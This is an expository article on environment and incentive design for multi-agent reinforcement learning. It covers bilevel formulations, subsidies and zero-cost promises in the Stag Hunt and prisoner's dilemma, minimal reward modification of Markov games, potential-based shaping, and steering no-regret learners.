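# Environment design for multi-agent reinforcement learning

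## The problem of choosing rules for agents that learn

Environment design is the study of how to influence a decision-maker by changing its surroundings when nobody can give it orders. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared world. In environment design for these agents, a designer sets the rewards, the rules of interaction or the physical layout of that world, and each agent adapts in pursuit of its own reward. The designer wants some outcome for the group, such as less congestion or a higher total income, and must find changes that achieve it at a tolerable cost.

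*A Gentle and Incomplete Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Schmidt and Beck, 2021) gives the example of an agency that sets tolls on parts of a highway network, after which each driver takes the route that requires the least time and money. The agency cannot assign routes, so it can only predict how drivers would respond to each possible set of tolls and choose the set that leads to the response it prefers. Authors in different fields call the designer a leader, principal, planner or mediator, and call the agents followers or players.

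### Agents, policies and Markov games

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its world, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The world then moves to a new state, often partly at random, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward. If the task has no end, researchers usually multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ below 1, which keeps the total finite. With a single agent, this setup is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

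A Markov game models several agents acting in a shared environment. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with N agents, a shared set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a starting state and a fixed number of steps. At every step, all agents act at once. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of the next state s′, given the current state s and the joint action a, which lists every agent's action. Agent n then receives its own reward rⁿ(s, a). Since both the reward and the next state depend on everyone's actions, a policy that does well with one set of partners may do badly with another. While the agents are learning, each one also faces an environment that changes as the others change their policies.

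The designer controls a list of numbers, the design parameters θ, which can change the rewards, written r_θ, and the transition rule, written P_θ. A tax changes r_θ, and a new wall or a wider road changes P_θ. Many real interventions could change both, such as a traffic signal that alters who moves and how long everyone waits. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, Wei, Han and Fu (2026) let the designer promise agent i a nonnegative side payment x(i, s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the agent then plans with its original reward plus the payment. In *Learning to Design Games*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017) have the designer choose the transition probabilities, and in their experiments the parameters describe the map of a maze.

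### A problem inside a problem

Let F(θ, π) be the designer's score when the agents follow the joint policy π in the game that θ defines, let C(θ) be the cost of the intervention, and let w be the weight that the designer gives to cost. The design problem is then:

maximise over θ: F(θ, π) − w · C(θ), where π is what the agents arrive at in game θ.

This is a bilevel problem. The designer optimises at the upper level, and one constraint is the result of the agents' own optimisation or learning at the lower level. The designer's objective F is often social welfare, a score for the whole group such as the sum of the agents' rewards, but it can be something else, such as revenue for a toll agency.

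The constraint on π makes the problem much harder. Schmidt and Beck give an example in which everything is linear. The leader chooses x to minimize x + 6y, and the follower then chooses the largest y that its own constraints allow. The leader could bring the total down to 3 if it controlled both numbers, but because the follower chooses y, it can get no lower than 39/7, or about 5.6. For x between roughly 1.4 and 2.9, the follower's reply also violates one of the leader's constraints, so the leader's permissible choices lie in two separate ranges. A search that improves x in small steps cannot cross from one range to the other.

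In the setting of Wei and colleagues, the agents do not affect one another. Each solves its own decision process, and only the designer's score depends on their joint behavior. The lower level therefore splits into one independent problem per agent, each with a well-defined best value. This no longer holds when agents interact, because what is best for one depends on what the others do. A two-action game can show the consequences.

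### The Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, two agents each choose to hunt or to gather. Hunting succeeds only if both take part, while gathering brings something in any case. Huang and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row agent's listed first:

| | Partner hunts | Partner gathers |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Gather** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The game has one equilibrium when both agents hunt, because an agent that switches to gathering gets 4 instead of 5. It has another when both gather, since hunting alone would earn an agent 0 instead of 2. The group earns a total of 10 when both hunt and 4 when both gather.

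Suppose an agent expects its partner to hunt with probability q. Hunting then yields 5q on average, and gathering yields 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q, so hunting is better only if q is above 2/3. An agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt or gather will therefore gather, which is why game theorists call joint gathering the risk-dominant equilibrium. According to Huang and colleagues, typical learning dynamics tend to select this equilibrium.

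If the designer pays a subsidy s to any agent that hunts, hunting brings 5q + s, and the threshold falls from 2/3 to (2 − s)/3. With a subsidy of 1, an agent will hunt if it expects its partner to hunt with probability above 1/3. With a subsidy above 2, the threshold is negative, so hunting is dominant (better whatever the partner does) and joint hunting is the only remaining equilibrium.

The subsidy solves the coordination problem, but the designer has to keep paying it. Both agents hunt in every round and each collects more than 2 per round, although neither would have a reason to stop hunting if the payments ended. If F is the sum of the original rewards, the subsidy raises it from 4 to 10 and costs slightly over 4 per round, so it is worthwhile as long as w is below about 1.5. Part of this cost comes from using a subsidy rather than a fine. A fine of more than 2 for gathering would also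 make hunting dominant, and neither agent would pay it once both hunt, but Huang and colleagues, like Wei and colleagues, allow only non-negative payments. Even within that limit, the designer can save money by attaching the payment to outcomes that the agents then avoid.

### Equilibrium or learning run

The phrase "what the agents arrive at" has two readings in the literature, and they can give different answers to the same design question.

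On the equilibrium reading, π is an equilibrium of the game that θ defines, and the designer compares the equilibria that different values of θ produce. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) take this approach in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, but replace Nash equilibrium with the broader notion of correlated equilibrium, in which a common signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by disobeying its recommendation. They note that a designer is well placed to supply such a signal.

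Huang and colleagues take the other reading, in which the lower level is a learning run of T updates. The agents begin with policies π₁. At each update t the designer adds payments uₜ to the rewards, and the next policies depend on the current ones and on the modified rewards. The designer maximises

β · goal(π_{T+1}) − the sum over t of cost(πₜ, uₜ),

where the goal function scores the policies at the end of the run, the cost function adds up the payments made under the policies of the moment, and β sets the balance between the two. What the designer chooses is now a plan for changing the payments as learning proceeds. Huang and colleagues also assume that the designer gets a single run, because real agents do not go back to their starting policies so that someone can try a different subsidy.

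The Stag Hunt shows that the readings can lead to very different subsidies. Suppose two identical learners start by hunting with probability 1/2 and shift gradually towards whichever action earns more. Without a subsidy, they drift towards gathering because 1/2 is below the threshold of 2/3. A subsidy of 0.6 lowers the threshold to about 0.47, so they drift towards hunting, and the designer can stop paying once their hunting probability has passed 2/3. A designer who considers only equilibria and wants to eliminate joint gathering permanently pays each agent more than 2 indefinitely.

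The cheaper plan relies on more information. Learners that begin with a hunting probability of 0.1 move toward hunting only if the subsidy exceeds 1.7. Learners that never hunt never receive the subsidy, so they cannot discover that hunting has become worthwhile unless they occasionally try it. An equilibrium analysis needs none of these details, but it leaves out how long the agents take to settle and whether they settle at all. No-regret learning partly connects the two readings. Under a no-regret rule, an agent's average reward approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Thoma and colleagues note that agents following certain rules of this kind converge to the set of correlated equilibria or to a somewhat larger set. This result does not determine which member of the set the agents end up near.

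On both readings, the agents' behaviour changes whenever θ does, so behaviour observed under the old rules is a poor basis for judging new ones. If both agents are gathering, a designer who estimates the cost of a 2.1 subsidy from their current behaviour will get zero, because nobody hunts. Once the agents have adapted by best response, the subsidy actually costs 4.2 per round. In principle, the designer must solve the lower-level problem again for every candidate θ. In the iterative scheme of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the designer adjusts the environment against the current policy, and the agent then retrains until it is optimal again. Other methods estimate the hypergradient, which is the derivative of the designer's objective with respect to θ, including the effect of the agents' response.

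The set of equilibria can also change as θ varies. Parts of it may disappear and new ones may appear, which is one reason Thoma and colleagues give for avoiding Nash equilibrium. The Stag Hunt has a third, mixed equilibrium, in which each agent hunts with probability (2 − s)/3. This probability falls as the subsidy s rises, and at s = 2 the mixed equilibrium merges with joint gathering. Above s = 2 both are gone and only joint hunting remains. Agents that had been gathering would switch entirely to hunting at that point, but a designer testing small changes in s below 2 would see no effect.

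### When the agents have more than one good answer

When several responses are equally good for the agents, the bilevel problem is not fully specified until the designer decides which one to assume. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) describes the two standard conventions. The optimistic convention assumes the agents choose the response that is best for the designer, while the pessimistic convention assumes they choose the one that is worst for the designer. Game theorists call these strong and weak Stackelberg equilibrium, respectively.

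Whether an optimal design exists can depend on whether the leader is optimistic or pessimistic about what an indifferent follower will do. In an example that Schmidt and Beck take from the literature, the leader picks x to minimise x² + y, and the follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. The follower picks y = 1 when x is positive and y = 0 when x is negative, and is indifferent when x = 0. The optimistic leader chooses x = 0, expects y = 0 and obtains the best possible score, 0. The pessimistic leader expects y = 1 at x = 0. Slightly negative values of x bring the score arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it, so the pessimistic problem has no solution.

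The pessimistic version is also harder to solve. Pujara and Sinha explain that if the lower-level problem is convex, one can rewrite the optimistic version as an ordinary single-level problem. One can't convert the pessimistic version as straightforwardly, because for every design one must also search for the most damaging of the agents' best responses, which in effect adds a third level.

Papers differ on how they assume an agent chooses between equally good actions. Wei and colleagues make the optimistic assumption that it chooses the one the leader prefers, which they consider suitable where followers are willing to favour the leader. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) assumes the worst case, because the designer wants to be certain of the result. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008)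 avoids ties by requiring the desired action to beat every alternative by at least a small margin ε.

For a single agent, that margin often adds little to the designer's payment. With interacting agents, the gap between optimism and pessimism can be the entire budget. Both agents in the Stag Hunt prefer joint hunting to joint gathering, so the two equilibria are not ties in the usual sense, but neither agent gains by unilaterally leaving either one. An optimistic designer pays nothing, because joint hunting is already an equilibrium at s = 0. A pessimistic designer must eliminate joint gathering, which is still an equilibrium at exactly s = 2, and so must pay more than 2, though there is no smallest sufficient amount. Neither approach is a prediction of what learners will do. Thoma and colleagues avoid both extremes by selecting the correlated equilibrium with maximum entropy, roughly the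 most random one. That selection is unique and mathematically convenient, but a given group of learners may not reach it.

### What an intervention costs

Papers differ in how they account for the cost of the designer's payments to agents. Wei and colleagues use a cost term that depends on the schedule of promised payments, whether or not the agents earn them. Huang and colleagues count only what the agents collect. In their main formulation, Zhang and Parkes cap the expected discounted total of payments instead of subtracting a cost. A large reward for something no agent will do therefore counts against the designer under the first rule but not under the other two.

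A limited budget also adds to the computational difficulty. Zhang and Parkes study one agent in a Markov decision process, with a designer who knows the agent's rewards. If the designer has already chosen a policy for the agent, linear programming finds the payments efficiently. If the designer instead wants the most valuable policy that the budget allows, the problem is NP-hard even with one agent, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Their proof turns the knapsack problem into a design problem. The agent passes a row of items and can take or leave each one. Carrying an item reduces the agent's reward by the item's weight, so the designer has to pay the agent that amount to take it. The budget corresponds to the knapsack's capacity, and finding the best policy within it is the same task as packing the most valuable knapsack.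 The hardness result concerns worst cases, though, and in experiments Zhang and Parkes handled problems with 20 states and 5 actions, including ones in which the designer had to infer the agent's rewards from its reactions to successive incentives.

### Where the idea comes from

Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the model of a leader who commits first and a follower who responds in his 1934 analysis of markets with two competing firms. Schmidt and Beck trace the modern bilevel formulation to a 1973 paper by Bracken and McGill on the cheapest mix of weapons for a military purpose. *Mathematical programs with equilibrium constraints* (Luo, Pang and Ralph, 1996) is a book on the extension in which the constraint is an equilibrium, with applications in engineering, economics and transport planning. Thoma and colleagues classify their incentive design problem as a program of this kind.

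Economics contributed mechanism design, which starts from a desired result and works back to rules that produce it. It closely resembles environment design, but Zhang, Chen and Parkes distinguish the two. Mechanism design centers on getting agents to reveal private information so that a central body can make a good decision on their behalf. In environment design, the agents take the actions themselves, and the designer infers what they want by watching them over repeated interactions. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish environment design from principal-agent theory in economics, which deals largely with hidden actions and monetary contracts. They mostly assume that the designer can see what the agent does, and they allow changes other than payments. In their example, a website owner rearranges the modules of a page so that visitors contribute more.

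"A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent" credits the concept of environment design to Zhang and Parkes (2008) and presents a general framework with four parts: an environment, a model of how the agent decides, a set of admissible changes, and a goal function that evaluates the result. The paper initially assumes that the agent does not consider how its present behaviour will affect the designer's later changes. This assumption is convenient but, as the paper acknowledges, restrictive when the designer is learning from that behaviour.

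In the same year, *Multiagent Policy Teaching* (Dufton and Larson, 2009) extended policy teaching to several agents with different rewards who act in one environment, so that every modification applies to all of them. The paper shows how to find the smallest set of incentives that leads every agent to a target policy, and how to detect that no such set exists. If none exists, the designer can look for a single set of incentives that leads as many agents as possible to the target. These agents do not interact either, so the designer avoids the problem of equilibrium selection but must still find one set of incentives that works for agents with different rewards.

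Environments can be designed to steer agents toward a particular outcome or, in a closely related line of work, to challenge them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues formulate a bilevel problem in which the environment can have any objective, but their experiments use an adversarial one, in which the agent looks for the shortest path through a maze while the designer redraws the maze to lengthen that path. Difficult mazes like these can be used to train more capable agents. The toll agency and the sponsor of a stag hunt instead want a particular outcome, so a change to the environment succeeds if self-interested agents reach that outcome and the result is worth the cost of the change.

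## Proofs about which outcomes changed rewards can bring about

The subsidy that guarantees joint hunting in the Stag Hunt costs the designer money in every round. The designer can get the same result for free by promising the money only to an agent that hunts while its partner gathers. Once both agents hunt, neither qualifies for a payment. In *K-Implementation*, first presented at a conference in 2003, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) work out when such promises are enough to bring about a desired outcome and what they cost.

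### Promises that the designer never has to keep

The designer in this theory can influence agents only by committing to non-negative payments that depend on the actions it observes. It cannot change the rules, forbid an action or fine anyone. It assumes only that no agent uses a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy is never worse and is better in at least one case. A schedule of payments is a k-implementation of an outcome if agents who avoid dominated strategies always produce that outcome, and the designer then pays at most k in total.

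Let z be the target outcome, with zᵢ the part that agent i plays and z₋ᵢ the part that the others play. Uᵢ is the agent's original reward and Vᵢ the payment. The designer pays agent i nothing unless it plays zᵢ. If the agent plays zᵢ while the others play x₋ᵢ, the payment must satisfy

Vᵢ(zᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ max over xᵢ of [Uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, x₋ᵢ)].

The right-hand side is the most that the agent could have gained by doing something else, so with this payment zᵢ is never worse than any alternative. Weak dominance also requires zᵢ to be strictly better somewhere. The designer can arrange that by promising a little extra in a case where the others depart from the target. Every agent then plays its part of z, and the only payments that fall due are those for the case x₋ᵢ = z₋ᵢ. The price of the outcome is therefore

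k(z) = sum over i of max over xᵢ of [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)].

Each term is the most that one agent could gain by deviating from z while the others stick to it. If z is a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain this way, so the price is zero. Otherwise at least one term is positive, which makes the price positive too. A pure outcome (one without randomisation) can therefore be implemented for free exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

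In the Stag Hunt, an agent whose partner gathers gets 2 by gathering and 0 by hunting, so the designer promises 2 to an agent that hunts alone. Hunting is then weakly dominant, because it yields the same as gathering (2) if the partner gathers and more (5 rather than 4) if the partner hunts. If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting yields 2 + 3q on average and gathering yields 2 + 2q, so hunting is better whenever q is above 0. Joint gathering remains an equilibrium at a promise of exactly 2, because an agent whose partner always gathers is indifferent. A promise of 2.1 removes that equilibrium, and the designer still hands out nothing once both agents hunt.

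The promise still requires some payments before that point. If each agent hunts with probability q, the expected payment for a promise of 2 is 4q(1 − q) per round, which peaks at 1 when q is 1/2 and falls to zero as q approaches 1. The unconditional subsidy, by contrast, costs the most when every agent hunts.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. It scales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, then adds 1 to an agent's reward whenever that agent plays its target action and at least one other agent does not. An agent can gain at most 1 by deviating, so the designer needs to know only the range of the rewards and which outcomes are equilibria.

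A designer can also use promises to determine which of two equally good equilibria the agents play. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two agents choose between a fast service provider, worth 6 to a sole user, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing a provider halves the payoff for each agent. The designer wants them to choose different providers, and promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is then dominant for agent 1 and the slow one for agent 2, so they never share and the designer never pays. Promises of 1 and 4 would have sufficed, but the larger promises cost the designer nothing extra as long as neither is collected.

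Randomised outcomes raise a problem because a designer who sees only actions cannot tell whether an agent tossed a fair coin before choosing. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that the designer can still bring about a mixed equilibrium without paying anything if the designer can inspect the agents' randomising procedures, as the administrator of a system that runs users' programs could. For designers who cannot inspect them, Monderer and Tennenholtz add a device that recommends actions to the agents, which makes it possible to bring about every mixed or correlated equilibrium without payment.

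### The price of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. Suppose that two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Defection is dominant, so joint cooperation is not an equilibrium, and the designer cannot bring it about without giving the agents extra reward.

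An agent gains 5 − 3 = 2 by defecting if its partner cooperates, and 1 − 0 = 1 if its partner defects. To make cooperation dominant, the designer must therefore pay a cooperator 2 when its partner cooperates and promise it at least 1 when its partner defects. At exactly these amounts, both actions give equal rewards in each case, so the designer raises the second promise above 1. This adds no cost when both agents cooperate, because the second promise is not paid then. The designer does pay each agent 2 in every round in which both cooperate. The price formula gives the same total, k = 2 + 2 = 4, and no schedule of non-negative payments can make cooperation dominant for less.

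The payments raise the sum of the original rewards from 2 to 6. A designer who values a unit of money as highly as a unit of the agents' reward gains 4 and spends 4, so it only breaks even. It must also keep paying after the agents have learned to cooperate, because defection becomes dominant again as soon as the payments end. In the Stag Hunt, the designer could stop paying at that point.

A designer who would accept any of several outcomes could search for the one that is cheapest to implement. Monderer and Tennenholtz offered a proof that this search is NP-hard in general, but later researchers found an error in it. Some instances that must be expensive for the proof to work have cheap implementations.

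### Making a chosen policy pair the only equilibrium of a Markov game

In a game with several moves, the designer may not see enough to apply the payment rule. Zhang, Farina and colleagues give a version of the Stag Hunt in which chance sometimes lets one player choose alone and sometimes lets all of them choose in turn until somebody picks the hare. The players cannot tell which case they are in. If an early player picks the hare, the later ones never move, so the designer cannot find out which of them would have hunted the stag and reward them. The designer could instead pay players who pick the stag when choosing alone, but it would then still be making payments when everyone hunts the stag, which is the target equilibrium. A designer who sees only the moves actually played therefore cannot always make an equilibrium weakly dominant without paying players at that equilibrium.

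*Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) studies a designer who can raise or lower the rewards of a two-player zero-sum Markov game before play begins. In such a game, one agent's gain is always the other's loss. The game lasts H periods, the transition probabilities stay fixed, and every reward must lie between −b and b. The designer chooses a policy for each agent, possibly randomised, and a target range for the game's value, which is the total reward the first agent expects in equilibrium. The designer then looks for the smallest change in rewards that puts the value in that range and makes the chosen pair the only Markov perfect equilibrium, that is, the only pair of policies in equilibrium from every state and period onward. Agents that find an equilibrium will then find the chosen one, whatever method they use.

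With a single state and a single period, the target is an equilibrium if each action that an agent's target policy uses earns the same value v against the other agent's target policy, and each action it leaves out earns strictly less. These conditions still allow a second equilibrium that mixes the same actions in different proportions. To exclude it, Wu and colleagues treat the mixing probabilities as the unknowns in a system of linear equations and require the system's matrix to be invertible, so that the system has only one solution.

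An invertible matrix is square, so both agents must use the same number of actions. To see why, suppose instead that agent 1 mixes two actions while agent 2 uses only one, and that agent 2's other actions are strictly worse. Agent 1 is indifferent between its two actions, so it can shift its probabilities slightly without loss. Agent 2's action is still the best reply, so the shifted pair is a second equilibrium.

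For the full Markov game, Wu and colleagues prove that a suitable reward table exists if and only if the two target policies use the same number of actions as each other in every state and period, and the desired range contains a value strictly between −Hb and Hb. Any pair of deterministic policies meets the first condition, since each agent uses one action at a time. To prove that the conditions suffice, they construct a generalised rock-paper-scissors game that has the target as its only equilibrium and a value of zero, and then rescale and shift the rewards.

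Finding the table with the lowest cost is harder, because invertibility is not a convex constraint. The Relax And Perturb algorithm first drops the invertibility requirement. It also replaces "strictly worse" with "worse by at least a small margin ι" and keeps all rewards a small distance λ inside their bounds. Because the target policies are fixed, the remaining conditions, including the equations that link each period to the next, are linear in the unknown rewards and values. Standard solvers can solve the problem efficiently if the cost function is convex. The algorithm then adds a tiny random multiple of the rock-paper-scissors game in each state and period. This keeps the target in equilibrium and makes the matrices invertible with probability 1.

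The output therefore meets all the original requirements with probability 1, as long as the margins are small enough that the desired value is still achievable. Its cost approaches the optimum as ι and λ shrink, provided that any change in the rewards changes the cost by at most a proportional amount. For costs such as the sum of absolute changes, the excess over the optimum is at most proportional to the larger margin. In tests, a laptop solved one-shot games with 512 actions per agent in about 10 seconds.

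For example, a simplified form of the finger game Morra has the reward table (2, −3; −3, 4) and a value of −1/12, so it slightly favours the second player. The algorithm changes the table to (2.04, −2.86; −2.86, 4), which makes the game fair and leaves the equilibrium probabilities at 7/12 and 5/12. Adding 1/12 to every entry would also work, with a total change of about 0.33, only slightly more than the algorithm's. The algorithm saves more in a five-action rock-paper-scissors game whose equilibrium uses two actions three times as often as the others. Altering two entries by 2 each makes all five actions equally likely, with half the total change needed to switch to a known five-action game with that property.

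Wu and colleagues distinguish a one-time cost for every entry that the designer changes from a "forever cost", which counts only changes to entries that the agents actually play. For a deterministic target, the forever cost can be zero, even if the target was not an equilibrium before. The designer leaves the target entry unchanged and lowers each agent's reward for deviating from it, which works unless that entry is already at a bound. Cooperation cost 4 per round in the prisoner's dilemma result because Monderer and Tennenholtz rule out fines, and lowering the reward for a deviation amounts to a fine. If fines were allowed, a fine of more than 2 for defection would also produce cooperation at no realised cost.

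Wu and colleagues left open what happens when rewards can take only certain values, such as grades or whole-number wages. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) answer this in *The Game Changer Problem* for one-shot games with deterministic targets. In a two-player zero-sum game, the designer needs at least three different values, because the first agent's reward at the target must be strictly higher than it would be if that agent deviated and strictly lower than it would be if the second agent deviated. In games that are not zero-sum, Han, Wu and colleagues aim to make each target action strictly dominant, which requires only two values, a high one for the target action and a low one for every other action.

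Restricting rewards to a finite list of values lets Han and colleagues compute an exact optimum, because the next value up or down is always definite. With continuous rewards, the inequalities are strict, so a redesign that satisfies them can often be made slightly smaller still, and there is no smallest one. In the Stag Hunt with whole-number rewards, for example, the smallest changes that make hunting strictly dominant add up to 3 per agent. With real-number rewards, any total above 2 is enough, but 2 itself is not.

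### Bonuses that leave the equilibria where they were

Sometimes a designer wants to help agents learn without altering what counts as a solution. Rewards that arrive only at the end of a long task, such as a goal in football, make learning slow, and an obvious remedy is to add bonuses for progress. The danger is that agents then pursue the bonuses. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that a single agent's best policy stays the same if the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

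F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the agent's discount factor and Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended this to Markov games.

The proof adds up the bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, each discounted to the start:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

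In the discounted sum of the shaping rewards, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first term goes to zero in an endless task if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. For tasks that end, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) sets the potential of every final state to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state. With the other agents' policies held fixed, it changes the return of all of an agent's policies by the same amount, so a best reply remains a best reply. This holds for every agent, even if each has its own potential, so the game keeps exactly the same Nash equilibria.

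Lu and colleagues also prove a converse, that any bonus on state changes that lacks this form alters the equilibrium of some game. In the game they construct, an agent can reach its destination directly or by a detour. Without the bonus, the direct route is better by half the amount by which the bonus departs from the potential form. Adding the bonus shifts the comparison by the full amount in favor of the detour, so the agent switches. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has no general guarantee.

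*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) stresses that the potential must depend on the state and not on what the other agents do. It contrasts such potentials with a scheme that gives each agent the sum of both agents' rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent whose partner cooperates would then get 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and an agent whose partner defects would get 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. This makes cooperation dominant, but only by changing the game. Potentials cannot help a designer escape a social dilemma in which no equilibrium is good.

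Potentials can still influence which equilibrium the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko analyse Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each action in each state. They prove that, given the same experience, an agent with potential-based bonuses makes the same choices as one without them whose table started out higher by Φ(s) in each state s. The bonuses therefore draw the agent early on towards states with high potential. For an agent learning alone, under conditions that guarantee it finds the best policy, this changes only how soon it does so. With several learners, each agent's early choices change what the others experience and learn, so the group can end up in a different equilibrium.

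In their experiment, the first agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents get 10 if they pick matching actions and lose 10 if they do not. Without bonuses, the agents learned to coordinate on the risky route in 72% of cases. This rose to 100% with bonuses derived from a potential that favoured coordination, and fell to 0% when the potential favoured mismatched actions. In the latter case, the agents settled on the safe route rather than learning to mismatch, which is not an equilibrium. Agents did learn to mismatch when they received a large bonus that was not derived from a potential.

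These results come from one small game, and Devlin and Kudenko knew the best outcome when they chose the helpful potential. The results still show that which equilibrium the agents reach can depend entirely on bonuses that, by the theorem, do not change the game's equilibria. A designer who compares only equilibria would wrongly predict that the helpful and harmful potentials have the same effect.

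### What the designer must know and the agents must believe

All these designs require the designer to know the game, but the cost of errors varies. In the Stag Hunt, the designer can guard against underestimating the temptation to gather by promising a larger payment. In the prisoner's dilemma, each unit of safety margin increases what the designer pays every round. Payments of any size can fail when an agent has private information. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe an agent that knows which of two games it is in, while the designer sees only its action, U or D. For one move by the other agent, U earns 0 and D earns 7 in the first game, but the designer needs U to be better. In the second game, U earns 5 and D earns 4, but the designer needs D to be better. Payments x for U and y for D would have to satisfy both x − y ≥ 7 and x − y ≤ −1, which is impossible.

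Zero-cost implementation also requires agents to believe that the designer would make a payment they will never receive if the scheme works. A person can learn about the promise by reading a contract, but a program that learns only from rewards discovers it, like a subsidy, only by triggering the payment. Large promises are also risky if agents can make deals with one another. If the designer promises 10 for hunting alone in the Stag Hunt, a pair collects 14 per round when one hunts and the other gathers, compared with 10 when both hunt, so they could profit by taking turns hunting alone.

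Finally, the agents must behave as the solution concept assumes. For zero-sum games, Wu and colleagues can rely on no-regret learners' average play approaching the unique equilibrium, although their play in individual rounds may not. Weak dominance gives less assurance, because a no-regret learner can keep using a dominated action wherever it earns as much as the dominant one. Zhang, Farina and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for the target action, which makes it strictly dominant. For joint hunting, promising 2.1 to a lone hunter already makes hunting strictly dominant, and the designer pays nothing when both agents hunt. If an agent is indifferent at the target itself, however, the designer has to pay the bonus there.

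## Proofs about steering agents while they learn

Steering means guiding agents to a target outcome while they are still learning, usually with payments. If a payment rule makes the target action strictly dominant, no-regret learners end up playing it. Until then they try other actions, and one agent's departure from the target can trigger payments to the others. The theorems on steering bound how often the agents miss the target along the way and how much the designer spends.

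### The steering problem

Zhang, Farina and colleagues posed the steering problem in 2023 and revised their paper in March 2026. In their setting, n agents play the same game for T rounds, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the target is a pure Nash equilibrium. The designer knows the game and sets non-negative payments for each round, but knows nothing about how the agents learn except a bound R(T) on their regret. An agent's regret is what the best fixed strategy would have earned over the T rounds, payments included, minus what the agent earned. The bound must grow more slowly than T, so that regret per round approaches zero. Many standard learning rules keep total regret to around √T.

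As T grows, the designer must drive both the average payment per round to each agent and the directness gap to zero. The directness gap measures how far play is from the target. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between the share of rounds in which the outcome occurred and its share under perfect play of the target. If each agent makes a single choice per round, the gap is twice the share of rounds in which at least one agent did not play the target.

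### The proof for one-shot games

The designer uses the payment rule from the previous section. An agent that plays its target action receives a small bonus α, plus 1 if at least one other agent does not play its own.

The proof first shows that an agent's target action always earns at least α more than any other action. If all the other agents play their target actions, no other action earns more in the original game, because the target is an equilibrium. The bonus then puts the target action ahead by at least α. If some other agent doesn't play its target action, the target action earns at least 0 + 1 + α, while any other action earns at most 1.

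An agent that plays another action in a share δ of the rounds therefore loses at least αδT compared with always playing its target action. This loss can't exceed the agent's regret. Zhang, Farina and colleagues let the regret bound scale with the range of possible rewards, which here runs from 0 to at most 3 because α is at most 1. So αδT ≤ 3R(T), which gives δ ≤ 3R(T)/(αT). Let ε = 4nR(T)/T. Summing over the n agents shows that the share of rounds in which any agent deviates from its target action is at most 3nR(T)/(αT), which is at most ε/α.

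Both demands are met. The directness gap is at most 2ε/α. Each agent collects the bonus at most once per round and the extra 1 only when another agent is off target, so its average payment is at most α + ε/α. A smaller bonus costs less per round but gives the agents less reason to stay on target. Setting α = √ε makes the two terms in the payment bound equal, and the gap and the average payment are then both at most 2√ε.

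For two agents with regret √T, ε equals 8/√T, and the theorem gives these limits:

| Rounds | Bound on gap and average payment | Rounds off target, at most | Total paid to each agent, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.18 | 8.9% | 179,000 |
| 10⁸ | 0.057 | 2.8% | 5.7 million |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.018 | 0.9% | 179 million |

The bound falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The average payment vanishes, but the total keeps growing.

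The rate is slow because the result covers every pure equilibrium, including those at which an agent is indifferent. The designer can achieve a much faster rate when the agents strictly prefer the target. In the Stag Hunt, promising 3 to a lone hunter makes hunting better than gathering by exactly 1 whatever the partner does, without any bonus. An agent whose regret is at most 1,000 over a million rounds can then gather at most 1,000 times, so the designer pays its partner at most 3,000 in total. With regret of √T, the average payment falls as T^(−1/2).

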